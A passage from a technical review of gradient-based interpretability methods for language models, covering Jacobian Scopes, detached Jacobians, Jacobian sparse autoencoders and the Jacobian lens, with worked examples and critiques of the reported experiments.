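Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use this shortcut to score the tokens of a prompt. Let y be the final vector just before the unembedding matrix W, and let Jₜ be the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. Then

influence of token t = length of vᵀJₜ

One backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens. The choice of v determines what the scores are about:

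| Method | v | What the scores concern |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The row of W for a chosen word | That word's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a change to y most alters the output probabilities | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | y scaled to length 1 | The model's confidence |

Temperature Scope works because lengthening y multiplies every logit by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution. As in edge attribution, the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the unchanged prompt, so Fisher Scope uses the second-order term. For a small change δ to the embedding of token t,

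KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀ Jₜᵀ F Jₜ δ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where p is the vector of output probabilities. Fisher Scope takes v to be the leading eigenvector of F. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounts for an average of only about 37% of the total sensitivity, but using 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

In one example, Semantic Scope attributes LLaMA-3.2's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". To test the scores more systematically, Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct word fell. They did this with 1,000 English passages and 1,000 German–English translations in six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the best Scope with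 the best older gradient method. The Scope did significantly better in ten, the result was inconclusive in one, and integrated gradients did better in the other.

The gains over older methods are modest. On the English passages in LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing random tokens lowered the log probability by 0.26, compared with 1.28 for tokens chosen by the best older method and 1.32 for those chosen by Fisher Scope. The largest average gain in any combination was 0.16. More surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scope do this well without being given the right word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on most.

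The ranking of methods also depends on the replacement value, as it does for circuits. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the embedding of a padding token instead of zeros, and a Scope then ranked first or tied for first in all 12 combinations. The table shows the drops in log probability for translation in Gemma-3 4B, the only combination in which another method outperformed the Scopes when zeros were used.

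| Method | Zeros | Padding token |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Temperature Scope | 0.99 | 0.48 |

Temperature Scope goes from the worst of the gradient methods to the best, although its token scores are the same in both columns.

Liu and colleagues argue that good results on this test show that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. The test supports a narrower claim, that high-scoring tokens tend to matter when they are removed as a group. An influence score is the largest effect that a small change of a given length could have in any direction. Zeroing an embedding is a large change in one direction, and its effect may be much smaller than the score suggests and may be positive or negative.

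The natural first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing an embedding is the negative of the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, as in attribution patching. The benchmark doesn't include this estimate. In the "gradient times input" baseline, Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors entry by entry and take the length of the result instead of adding up its entries. They also take the length of the integrated gradients vector, so those scores lose their signs and no longer add up to the change in the output.

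Liu and colleagues also start their integrated gradients from an all-zero prompt. Near that baseline, the gradients are very large and concentrated on the first few tokens, which attention heads often favour regardless of the text. They conclude that path integration made the attributions worse while using about 20 times the computation. This is good evidence against the all-zero baseline, but we can infer little from it about paths between two real prompts.

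The scores also don't show how a model uses the tokens. When LLaMA-3.2 continues a chaotic series of numbers, Temperature Scope gives high scores to earlier stretches that resemble the latest one. This fits the theory that the model finds the closest match and copies what came next. But Jₜ combines every route from the embedding to the output, so identifying the heads that do the matching would require intervening inside the model.

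### A linear map that reproduces the output

The ordinary Jacobian predicts changes in the output, and multiplying it by the input doesn't generally give the output itself. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructs a different matrix, the detached Jacobian, that does. The method relies on the fact that many current models have no constant terms and consist of operations of the form A(x)·x, where A(x) depends on the input. One runs the model, freezes every A(x) at its current value, and differentiates only through the remaining x:

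- In normalisation, the scaling factor is frozen.
- In attention, the attention weights are frozen, but the vectors that they combine are not.
- In the MLP, the gate (the factor that controls how much of each number passes through) is frozen.

The frozen model is linear, and the output y is then exactly the sum of one term per token,

y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + …

where Jᵢ⁺ is the detached Jacobian for token i and xᵢ is its embedding. In Qwen 3 14B, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the rounding error of the computer. The ordinary Jacobian times the input came nowhere near the output. Golden's preprint *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) also covers a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, at lower numerical precision. The full matrices for a prompt of eight tokens take about 10 seconds to compute for Llama 3.2 3B.

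Golden interprets the matrices using their singular vectors. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The unembedding matrix maps the leading left singular vectors to tokens that include "most" and "first". The right singular vectors are closest to the embeddings of words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and of some words with no clear relation to the prompt. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

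Golden infers from the low rank that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole computation. Whether they are enough also depends on the input. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the stable rank is 1.01. But an input with components of 0.1 along the first right singular vector and 5 along the second produces output components of 1 and 5, so most of the output comes from the direction we would ignore if we relied on the stable rank.

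### Why an exact map can give wrong predictions

Reproducing one output is a weak requirement because infinitely many matrices can do it. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x to y exactly, whatever network produced them. In Llama 3.2 3B, matching the output imposes only 3,072 conditions on matrices with 9.4 million entries per token.

The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary choice because it follows the model's own operations, but those operations can be frozen in more than one way. Suppose a unit outputs a·b, with a = 2 and b = 3. Freezing b gives the map 3a, and freezing a gives 2b. Both give the correct output of 6, but each implies that the frozen quantity has no effect. The MLPs in Llama 3 also multiply two quantities, and Golden freezes the first. Freezing the second instead, along with the sigmoid factor in the first, would give the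 same output with a different matrix.

For the Swish function, x·sigmoid(x), the sigmoid is 0.881 at x = 2. Holding the sigmoid fixed at that value gives the frozen map 0.881x, which has a slope of 0.881. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is 1.091 because it also includes how the sigmoid changes with x.

| x | True value | Frozen map | Estimate from the ordinary derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
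| 1.9 | 1.653 | 1.674 | 1.653 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |

The frozen map is wrong even for a small change. When x falls from 2 to 1.9, it predicts that Swish(x) drops by 0.088, but the true drop is 0.109. It is correct at zero only because Swish(0) is zero and a linear map without a constant term always maps zero to zero.

That exception doesn't apply when one removes a single token from a longer prompt. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens equal weight and their values are 4 and 2, so the output is 3. The frozen map attributes 2 of this to the first token and predicts an output of 1 without it. But if zeroing the first token's embedding also reduces its attention weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the second token's weight rises to 0.9 and the true output is 1.8.

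Freezing the attention weights therefore removes every way a token can change where a head attends. In the name task, for example, four heads work mainly by changing the name movers' queries. The detached Jacobian omits this effect, which the ordinary Jacobian includes to first order.

The detached Jacobian gives the exact effect of removing token i when a researcher holds all the attention weights, gates and scaling factors at their recorded values. The output changes by −Jᵢ⁺xᵢ. It is therefore a good way to divide an output among the tokens, given where the model attended. How well the Jacobian predicts an ordinary ablation depends on how much the frozen terms would have changed.

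Golden writes that the map holds only at the input where it is computed, and that it is "extremely different" a short distance away. He says this matters less for language models because their inputs are always separate tokens, so there is no need to explore the points between them. But replacing or removing a token produces another input, usually a distant one, and the matrix has to be computed again there.

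Golden's steering experiment nevertheless applies a matrix computed for one input to another. He computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes these pilot results, one example in each of three models, as validation that the matrix captures real semantic representations.

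A simpler explanation is that multiplying by the matrix may amount to adding a fixed "bridge" vector, because a matrix with one dominant singular value sends almost any input along the same output direction. Comparing the two interventions on many prompts would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

### Training features to have few connections

Even an accurate Jacobian is hard to interpret if every entry matters. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore train the features themselves so that most of the entries between them are close to zero. They put one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and each keeps only its 32 most active features at every token. The training loss is

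reconstruction error of both autoencoders + (λ/32²) × sum of the absolute Jacobian entries

where λ sets how strongly the training favours a sparse Jacobian. A large entry then means that, at this token, a particular output feature responds strongly to a particular input feature.

With about 32,000 features on each side, the matrix would have a billion entries per token. But only 32 features are active on each side, and the method sets the entries for the others to zero, leaving 32 × 32 = 1,024 to compute. For the MLPs in the Pythia models, the chain rule gives these entries in three matrix multiplications without backward passes. Training a pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder.

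In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the training greatly reduced the number of large entries. Farnik and colleagues found that measures depending mostly on a few large entries stayed roughly the same, so most of the change was a real increase in sparsity rather than all the entries shrinking. At moderate values of λ, the features were about as easy to interpret as ordinary ones and preserved the model's performance nearly as well. One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M links two features that are active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't".

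In a control experiment, the Jacobians of trained models were sparser than those of models with randomly re-initialised weights, and the new training method also increased sparsity more in the trained models. This matters because earlier work had found that ordinary sparse autoencoders get about the same interpretability scores on random models as on trained ones. The difference suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model learned, although it doesn't validate any individual connection.

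Farnik and colleagues also tested whether the entries predict larger changes. They lowered one input feature by 1 (a typical active value is 2.5) and recorded the change in one output feature. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the entry predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. When they examined 10,000 pairs more closely, 88% of the relationships were linear, 10% were linear on one side of a threshold and flat on the other, and 2% were neither.

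The 97.7% is less reassuring than it looks, because most entries are tiny. In that layer, the median pair of features has an average absolute entry of about 0.0007, so for most pairs the correct prediction is that the output feature barely changes. The failures are mainly a cluster of pairs whose entry is near zero but whose output feature changes a lot, because the input feature was just above a threshold and lowering it switched the output feature off.

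If about 2.3% of the 1,024 pairs at a token behave like this, the matrix misses around 24 strong connections per token, which could be a sizeable share of all the strong ones. Ablating an input feature completely typically changes it by 2.5 rather than 1, so it would probably cross such thresholds more often. The matrix also can't show that a change would activate an inactive feature, because the entries for inactive features are zero by construction.

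A sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee that the computation has few connections, as Farnik and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the "or" network, min(1, a + b), depends on both inputs, but its Jacobian is zero at a = b = 1. Their linearity result is good evidence that this is uncommon within one MLP layer of the models they tested. They have not extended the method to attention, to several layers at once, or to the gated MLPs in most recent models. A single Jacobian is likely to be less accurate across several layers because of the curvature that Zhang and Wang measured.

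## What does averaging the Jacobian over many contexts reveal?

Golden had to recompute his matrix for every new input. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts instead gives one fixed matrix per layer, which is less accurate for any given prompt but can be reused on all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, July 2026) uses such matrices to translate a model's intermediate activations into words, and calls the method the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, on average across contexts. The list often includes a step in the model's reasoning that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But averaging cancels effects that change sign between contexts, so the list can omit something important.

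### From derivatives to a list of words

Let h(t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. Let z(t′) be the residual stream near the end of the model, at position t or any later position t′. The lens matrix for layer ℓ is

J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

Gurnee and colleagues computed it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, similar to the text that language models first train on:

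1. Run the model on a passage and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one of the numbers that make up z and add it up over all positions. One backward pass gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every earlier activation. A token can't affect the positions before it, so only the current and later positions contribute.
3. Average these derivatives over the source positions t. This gives one row of the matrix, for all layers at once.
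4. Repeat for every other number in z, then average the matrices over the passages.

This takes about 3 million backward passes for a residual stream of 3,072 numbers, but it only has to be done once per model. Step 2 sums over the later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If all passages have the same length and every pair of positions has equal weight, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation in the next step removes.

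To read an activation h, one computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. In effect, J replaces all the layers after ℓ. Sonnet 4.5 continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and at intermediate layers the lens lists "spider".

Each row of WJ is the lens vector of one token. The dot product of this vector with the activation gives the token's score before normalisation. The vector is also the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the token's logit most on average (Murphy and Brostow, 2026, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*).

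The lens multiplies a whole activation by a derivative. In Golden's tests, this product didn't reproduce the output even for the prompt the derivative came from, so the lens's list is better read as a ranking of tendencies than as a forecast. Its scores also don't add up to any change in the output, unlike path-integrated scores.

### Why average over contexts?

Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in each of four contexts. In each context it also raises the logit of one other word by 1.2. That word is "eight" in a question about legs, and "web", "silk" and "venom" in the three other texts. In any single context, the other word's logit rises more than that of "spider". Averaged over all four, the logit of "spider" still rises by 0.5, while those of the other words rise by only 0.3 each.

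Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word. A Jacobian from a single prompt combines that disposition with how the model is using the concept in that prompt. Averaging separates the two only if the prompts are varied. If they were all about legs, "eight" would come first in the average as well.

The idea of averaging the Jacobian comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who studied how language models retrieve facts. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Hernandez's team averaged it over a handful of examples of one relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. The resulting matrix approximated the model's own mapping, turning the representation of "Miles Davis" into one of "trumpet". Each relation needed its own matrix. The Jacobian lens instead averages over ordinary text and maps activations to the whole vocabulary.

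### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn intermediate activations into ranked tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, which amounts to setting J to the identity matrix. This assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle of the model as at the end. The tuned lens trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer to match the model's final output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the tuned lens's developers found that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

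Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a known concept that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often the concept reached the top k tokens at any layer, for many values of k. They also ablated each lens's direction for the concept and measured the KL divergence from the normal output.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
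|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate concept | Second | Last | First on all six sets |
| Effect of ablating the direction, two-step questions | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
| Predicting the next token | Better than the Jacobian lens in most layers | Best | Worst in most layers |

On one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below about 58% of the model's depth it gives only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onwards. Because it is trained to predict the output, it tends to skip the intermediate steps. In the first third of the layers, its readout depends little on the activation. Without its constant vector, which is the same for every input, the readout there is almost the same as the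 logit lens's, so its better predictions come from that vector.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens is large on four of the six sets but modest on two-step questions and word associations. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful in practice. The test is easier than reading an unfamiliar activation, where a researcher has to pick the relevant word out of a long list. In the test, the word is known in advance, and a lens gets full credit even if the word appears at only one layer.

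The ablation result is partly expected, because the lens's directions come from derivatives of the output and so should affect it more than directions chosen for another purpose. The comparison does show that derivatives averaged over other texts still matter on new prompts. But ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along each direction, and the size of that part may differ between lenses. A control that removes the same amount each time would show whether the result comes from the choice of directions or from how much was removed.

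Ablating the directions from the logit and tuned lenses still had about half the effect, and Li and colleagues had redirected a model's answers by patching along directions they decoded with the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in saying that these lenses are largely of no use for interventions.

### How much the recipe matters

Gurnee and colleagues varied most of the choices in the calculation, and the results changed little:

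| Choice | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of passages | 1 to 1,000 | Ten are enough to beat both older lenses; more help modestly |
| Target layer | Last or next to last | Stopping one layer early avoids some noisy tokens |
| Attention weights | Free or frozen | Freezing can increase the effect of ablating the directions |
| Combining passages | Mean or median | Similar |
| Kind of text | Restricted topics; first few tokens left out | No meaningful improvement |

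Freezing the attention weights doesn't make the lens worse, which is a little surprising given how much freezing them left out of Golden's matrix. But the lens only has to find a word's direction, not predict the effect of removing a token.

In the test of target layers, stopping at the next-to-last layer revealed slightly more intermediate concepts, perhaps because the last layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities. Stopping there is the default for Sonnet 4.5.

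Comparisons between models also provide evidence that the matrix adds something to the unembedding. Murphy and Brostow computed lens vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families and compared which words have similar vectors in each model. On a scale from 0 for unrelated patterns of similarity to 1 for matching ones, pairs of models from different families scored an average of 0.64 on their unembedding vectors alone. Lens vectors scored 0.78 at 87% depth but only 0.50 at the first layer. So in late layers, multiplying by the Jacobian brings out structure that independently trained models share, but in the earliest layers it seems to obscure some of that structure.

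### J-space

A vocabulary contains far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation exactly, and in many different ways. To measure how much of an activation consists of nameable concepts, one must therefore limit the number of vectors combined.

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most k lens vectors, where the weights are non-negative and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set. They approximate it using gradient pursuit, an algorithm that chooses a few vectors and their weights.

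If three lens vectors in a plane point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and k = 1, J-space consists of three rays. The nearest point on these rays to the activation (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), which has 4.5/5 = 90% of the activation's squared length. The remainder is (0.5, −0.5). With k = 2, J-space would include (2, 1) itself, but it would still exclude (−1, −1) because the weights can't be negative.

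Adding any vector, even a random one, improves the fit to an activation somewhat, so Gurnee and colleagues stop adding lens vectors when the next one helps less than a random vector would. In Sonnet 4.5, the median number of lens vectors is near zero in the first third of the layers and then rises to about 25. With that many vectors, J-space explains at most 10% more of the activations' variance than an equal number of random directions does.

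It also depends on the coordinates. Murphy and Brostow point out that one can multiply the residual stream at a layer by any invertible matrix, and undo this in the following layers, without changing what the network computes. The lens readout stays the same too. Lengths and angles generally change, however, and a share of variance is a ratio of squared lengths. (They use "J-space" for the arrangement of the lens vectors, not for the sparse sums.)

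Many of the top 25 tokens in a readout may represent one shared topic, so a count of 25 doesn't mean that the activation holds 25 ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the top 25 tokens of at least one layer, and only one or two were in the top 25 at any given layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few, including words it had not read yet. After "shark" alone, the readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". A word's presence in the readout therefore doesn't show that the model has read it.

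### What a readout can miss

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it shows only part of a word that spans several tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for these words. For each word, they average the activations just before it, subtract the average for all other words, and multiply the result by the inverse covariance of the activations. The template lens finds words of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens gets much worse as the number of tokens increases. But the template lens needs several hundred forward passes per word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer.

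**Relations between concepts.** A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are connected.

At some positions, the lens's top tokens make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is noise from the averaging, a concept without a single-token name, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise. Their examples are typical in their experience, but they have not measured how often unreadable positions occur, so someone using the lens on new text has no known error rate.

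The lens measures an activation's average effect across many contexts, so a word it lists may have no influence on the answer to the current prompt. Testing for that influence requires a separate intervention.

In the last few layers, the readout turns into the model's next-token prediction. In roughly the first third of the layers, it is mostly noise. The early activations may not yet contain anything the model could output as words, or they may contain such content in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't translate.

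Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at that depth without using the lens. They mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, inserted the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …", and followed the activation through the layers. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's to the other's as the proportions changed. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one country's activation until the proportions reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other's.

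So the model does change near the point where readouts become meaningful. The earlier layers may still have nameable content, because a layer can respond smoothly to a mixture of countries and still represent each unmixed country clearly. The names of unmixed countries began to appear in the readout after only a few layers.

### Is the lens a kind of regression?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offered a mathematical account in August 2026, which they describe as work in progress. Let y be the final residual stream averaged over the current and later positions, and suppose y = f(h) for some smooth function f. The best linear prediction of y from h, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

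W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

They show that this equals the average Jacobian if h follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The proof first uses integration by parts to rewrite the average slope of f:

average of J(h) = −average of f(h)s(h)ᵀ

Here s(h) is the gradient of the log probability density of h. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives Cov(f(h), h)Σ⁻¹, which is W*. This is a form of Stein's lemma.

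The function f(h) = h³, where h is a single number, shows how much the Gaussian assumption matters. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is instead almost always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the least-squares slope is about 1 because h³ is nearly equal to h.

Yan and colleagues distinguish two sources of error: a linear approximation can't reproduce the curvature of f, and the average Jacobian differs from the best linear slope when h isn't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, so they attribute the lens's failure in early layers to these errors. This supports the view that the problem there lies in the lens, though the early activations may also contain less to decode.

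The formula for the total error adds the squared prediction error to the squared difference between the slopes, which are different kinds of quantity. The sum is correct only if the difference in slopes is weighted by the covariance of h, or if that covariance is the identity matrix. The layer-by-layer trend is therefore more convincing than the exact totals.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A second problem is that the final state depends on activations at other positions as well as on h. For example, the toy network y = 3a + 2b does not use c, a copy of a. If a and b vary independently, predicting y from c alone gives a slope of 3, although the derivative of y with respect to c is 0. If c and a are at different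 token positions, regression therefore attributes an effect to c that the Jacobian lens does not. Gurnee and colleagues mention both problems when they use Stein's lemma to motivate the template lens.

I think the regression view is most useful as a rough explanation of why an average of local slopes can work as a readout. It probably understates how much the Jacobian lens differs from a trained predictor. The difference is clear in the comparison with the tuned lens.

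### Which positions dominate the average?

Yan and colleagues also measured the "energy" of each pair of positions, which is the squared size of the Jacobian from one to the other. A small share of the pairs has most of the energy. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, and these links mainly help to predict the next token. Others involve particular positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

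They then built lenses from the highest-energy pairs alone, using 200 examples, and counted the combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept reached the top ten tokens:

| Pairs in the average | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Top 20% by energy | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 |
| Only pairs with the same position | 17.07 |
| Only pairs with different positions | 15.02 |

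Keeping the top 20% raised the count on five of the six task sets and lowered it slightly on two-step questions. The low-energy pairs therefore seem to add mostly noise. But the count goes up when a concept appears in more places, so the gain doesn't mean the filtered lens finds concepts that the original misses.

Same-position and different-position pairs both help find concepts, though Yan and colleagues had expected the two to be easier to separate. Gurnee and colleagues' median test doesn't conflict with the concentration of energy, because they averaged the positions within each passage before taking the median across passages.

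### Which directions survive the averaging?

Energy ignores signs, so it can't show whether the effects in different places add up or cancel. Ostrow and colleagues address this in their October 2026 analysis. Let Kv be the effect of a unit nudge v on the final residual stream, for a given context and number of tokens ahead. They define three quantities:

- Magnitude a: the average length of Kv over all contexts and distances.
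- Lag coherence ρ_τ: how much of this length remains after averaging Kv over distances within each context.
- Context coherence ρ_c: how much of what is left remains after averaging over contexts as well.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, and the length of Jv is a × ρ_τ × ρ_c. In the table below, Kv is a single number, and each context has two later tokens.

| Direction | Context A | Context B | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Length of Jv |
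|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alternates between tokens | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| Reverses between contexts | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4, 2 | 2, −4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |

The steady direction has the smallest effect in any single context but the largest in the lens, which averages over contexts. Ostrow and colleagues expect the lens to give more weight to information that changes slowly, such as a document's topic, than to information that changes with every word, such as its part of speech. A feature would also get a low weight if other text, such as a statement that today is opposite day, can reverse its effect.

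The product formula is true of any average of matrices, so it holds for language models too. But we need to test whether the three quantities predict the lens's results in a trained network.

For this test, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three independent hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. The tokens showed the states only some of the time, so the model had to keep track of them. The researchers could vary mainly one of the three quantities at a time by changing how long each variable's state persisted, how fast it moved around the ring, or how often a key inverted the displayed state. They used a Bayes filter, the best possible method of tracking the states, to calculate the expected order of the variables in the lens.

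The transformers' lenses ranked the variables as predicted for magnitude in every training run. For lag coherence, the ranking matched the prediction in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The theory also predicted, to within about 0.07, how persistent one variable had to be to overtake another.

The results for context coherence were noisier. The variables ranked in the predicted order, but the one with a predicted coherence of 0 had a much higher coherence in the transformer. Some lens directions also matched other things, such as whether the current token showed the states at all.

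Ostrow and colleagues say that the theory is consistent with J-space's small share of variance. It is equally consistent with a large share, since they prove that the directions favoured by averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The theory shows that a small share doesn't imply a weak effect, but it doesn't predict the 10% figure.

Their formula also starts from the next token, whereas the original lens includes the effect at the current position. When Yan and colleagues left out the current position in their experiment, the count of intermediate concepts fell from 18.71 to 15.02, so the theory omits a part of the lens that matters in a real model.

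The theory suggests a way to look for some of what the standard lens suppresses. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the Jacobian for a token τ steps ahead by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. With ω = π, this factor changes sign at every step, so the alternating direction in the table gets a weight of 3 and the steady one gets 0. In the toy transformers, changing ω picked out the variables that moved at the matching speed. They have not yet tried this method on a language model.

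## What happened when the directions found by the Jacobian lens were ablated or swapped?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words in a lens readout influence the current answer. They swapped or ablated directions taken from the Jacobian while the model ran. Swapping one unspoken concept for another changed the answer to match the new concept on up to 70% of two-step questions. Ablating the ten strongest directions at each position disrupted two-step reasoning but hardly affected simple classification. An attempt to reproduce the findings on an open model only partly succeeded.

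### Swapping a spider for an ant

On the prompt about the legs of the animal that spins webs, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation h. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors of these words. Then

- c = V⁺h
- h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c are the weights with which the two vectors best reproduce h, and "swap" exchanges them.

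Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and h is (5.6, 0.8, 7). The weights are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". After the swap they are 1 and 5, which gives h′ = (4, 4, 7). The third number stays the same because neither vector has a component there.

The researchers made this edit at every token position and throughout a band of layers, which makes it harder for later layers to restore the original concept. The edit changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". It resembles activation patching more than ablation because it inserts a particular wrong concept, but it doesn't require a second prompt.

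Swaps also changed the model's output in examples of planning and translation. Sonnet 4.5 normally completed a rhyming couplet with "coming fight". Swapping the lens vector of "fight" for that of "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model normally answered with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping the lens vectors of the English words "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

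Gurnee and colleagues systematically tested swaps on 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. A swap succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the model would rarely produce that particular answer.

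In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animals, took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping answers, such as "8" and "6", directly. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the lens vector for "ant" contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

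The researchers also tested whether different computations use the same vector. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the edit was twice as strong. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly present in the activations before the swap. The model may represent small numbers along directions that differ from the lens vectors, so it could still be using a concept when a swap fails.

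### The J-space part of a concept and the rest

These swaps show that lens directions matter, but other directions that represent the same concept might matter just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found each concept's representation without the lens. For the two-step questions, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which is a sum of 25 lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the remainder.

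They did the same in a simpler experiment, where the model thinks of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The J-space part in this experiment used 16 lens vectors. In the table, a two-step question counts as a success if the desired answer ranked first, and a naming trial counts as one if the desired answer ranked among the top five.

| What the researchers swapped | Two-step questions | Naming an item |
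|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the representation | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with re-entry into J-space blocked | 6% | 0% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance in the first experiment and 6–7% in the second. In the naming experiment, the researchers made all the edits the same size, so the larger effect of the J-space part was not due to a larger edit.

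To block re-entry into J-space, the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run. This control is like holding a later component fixed to separate direct from indirect effects. Most of the remainder's 28% was indirect, because later layers use the remainder to write the new concept into J-space.

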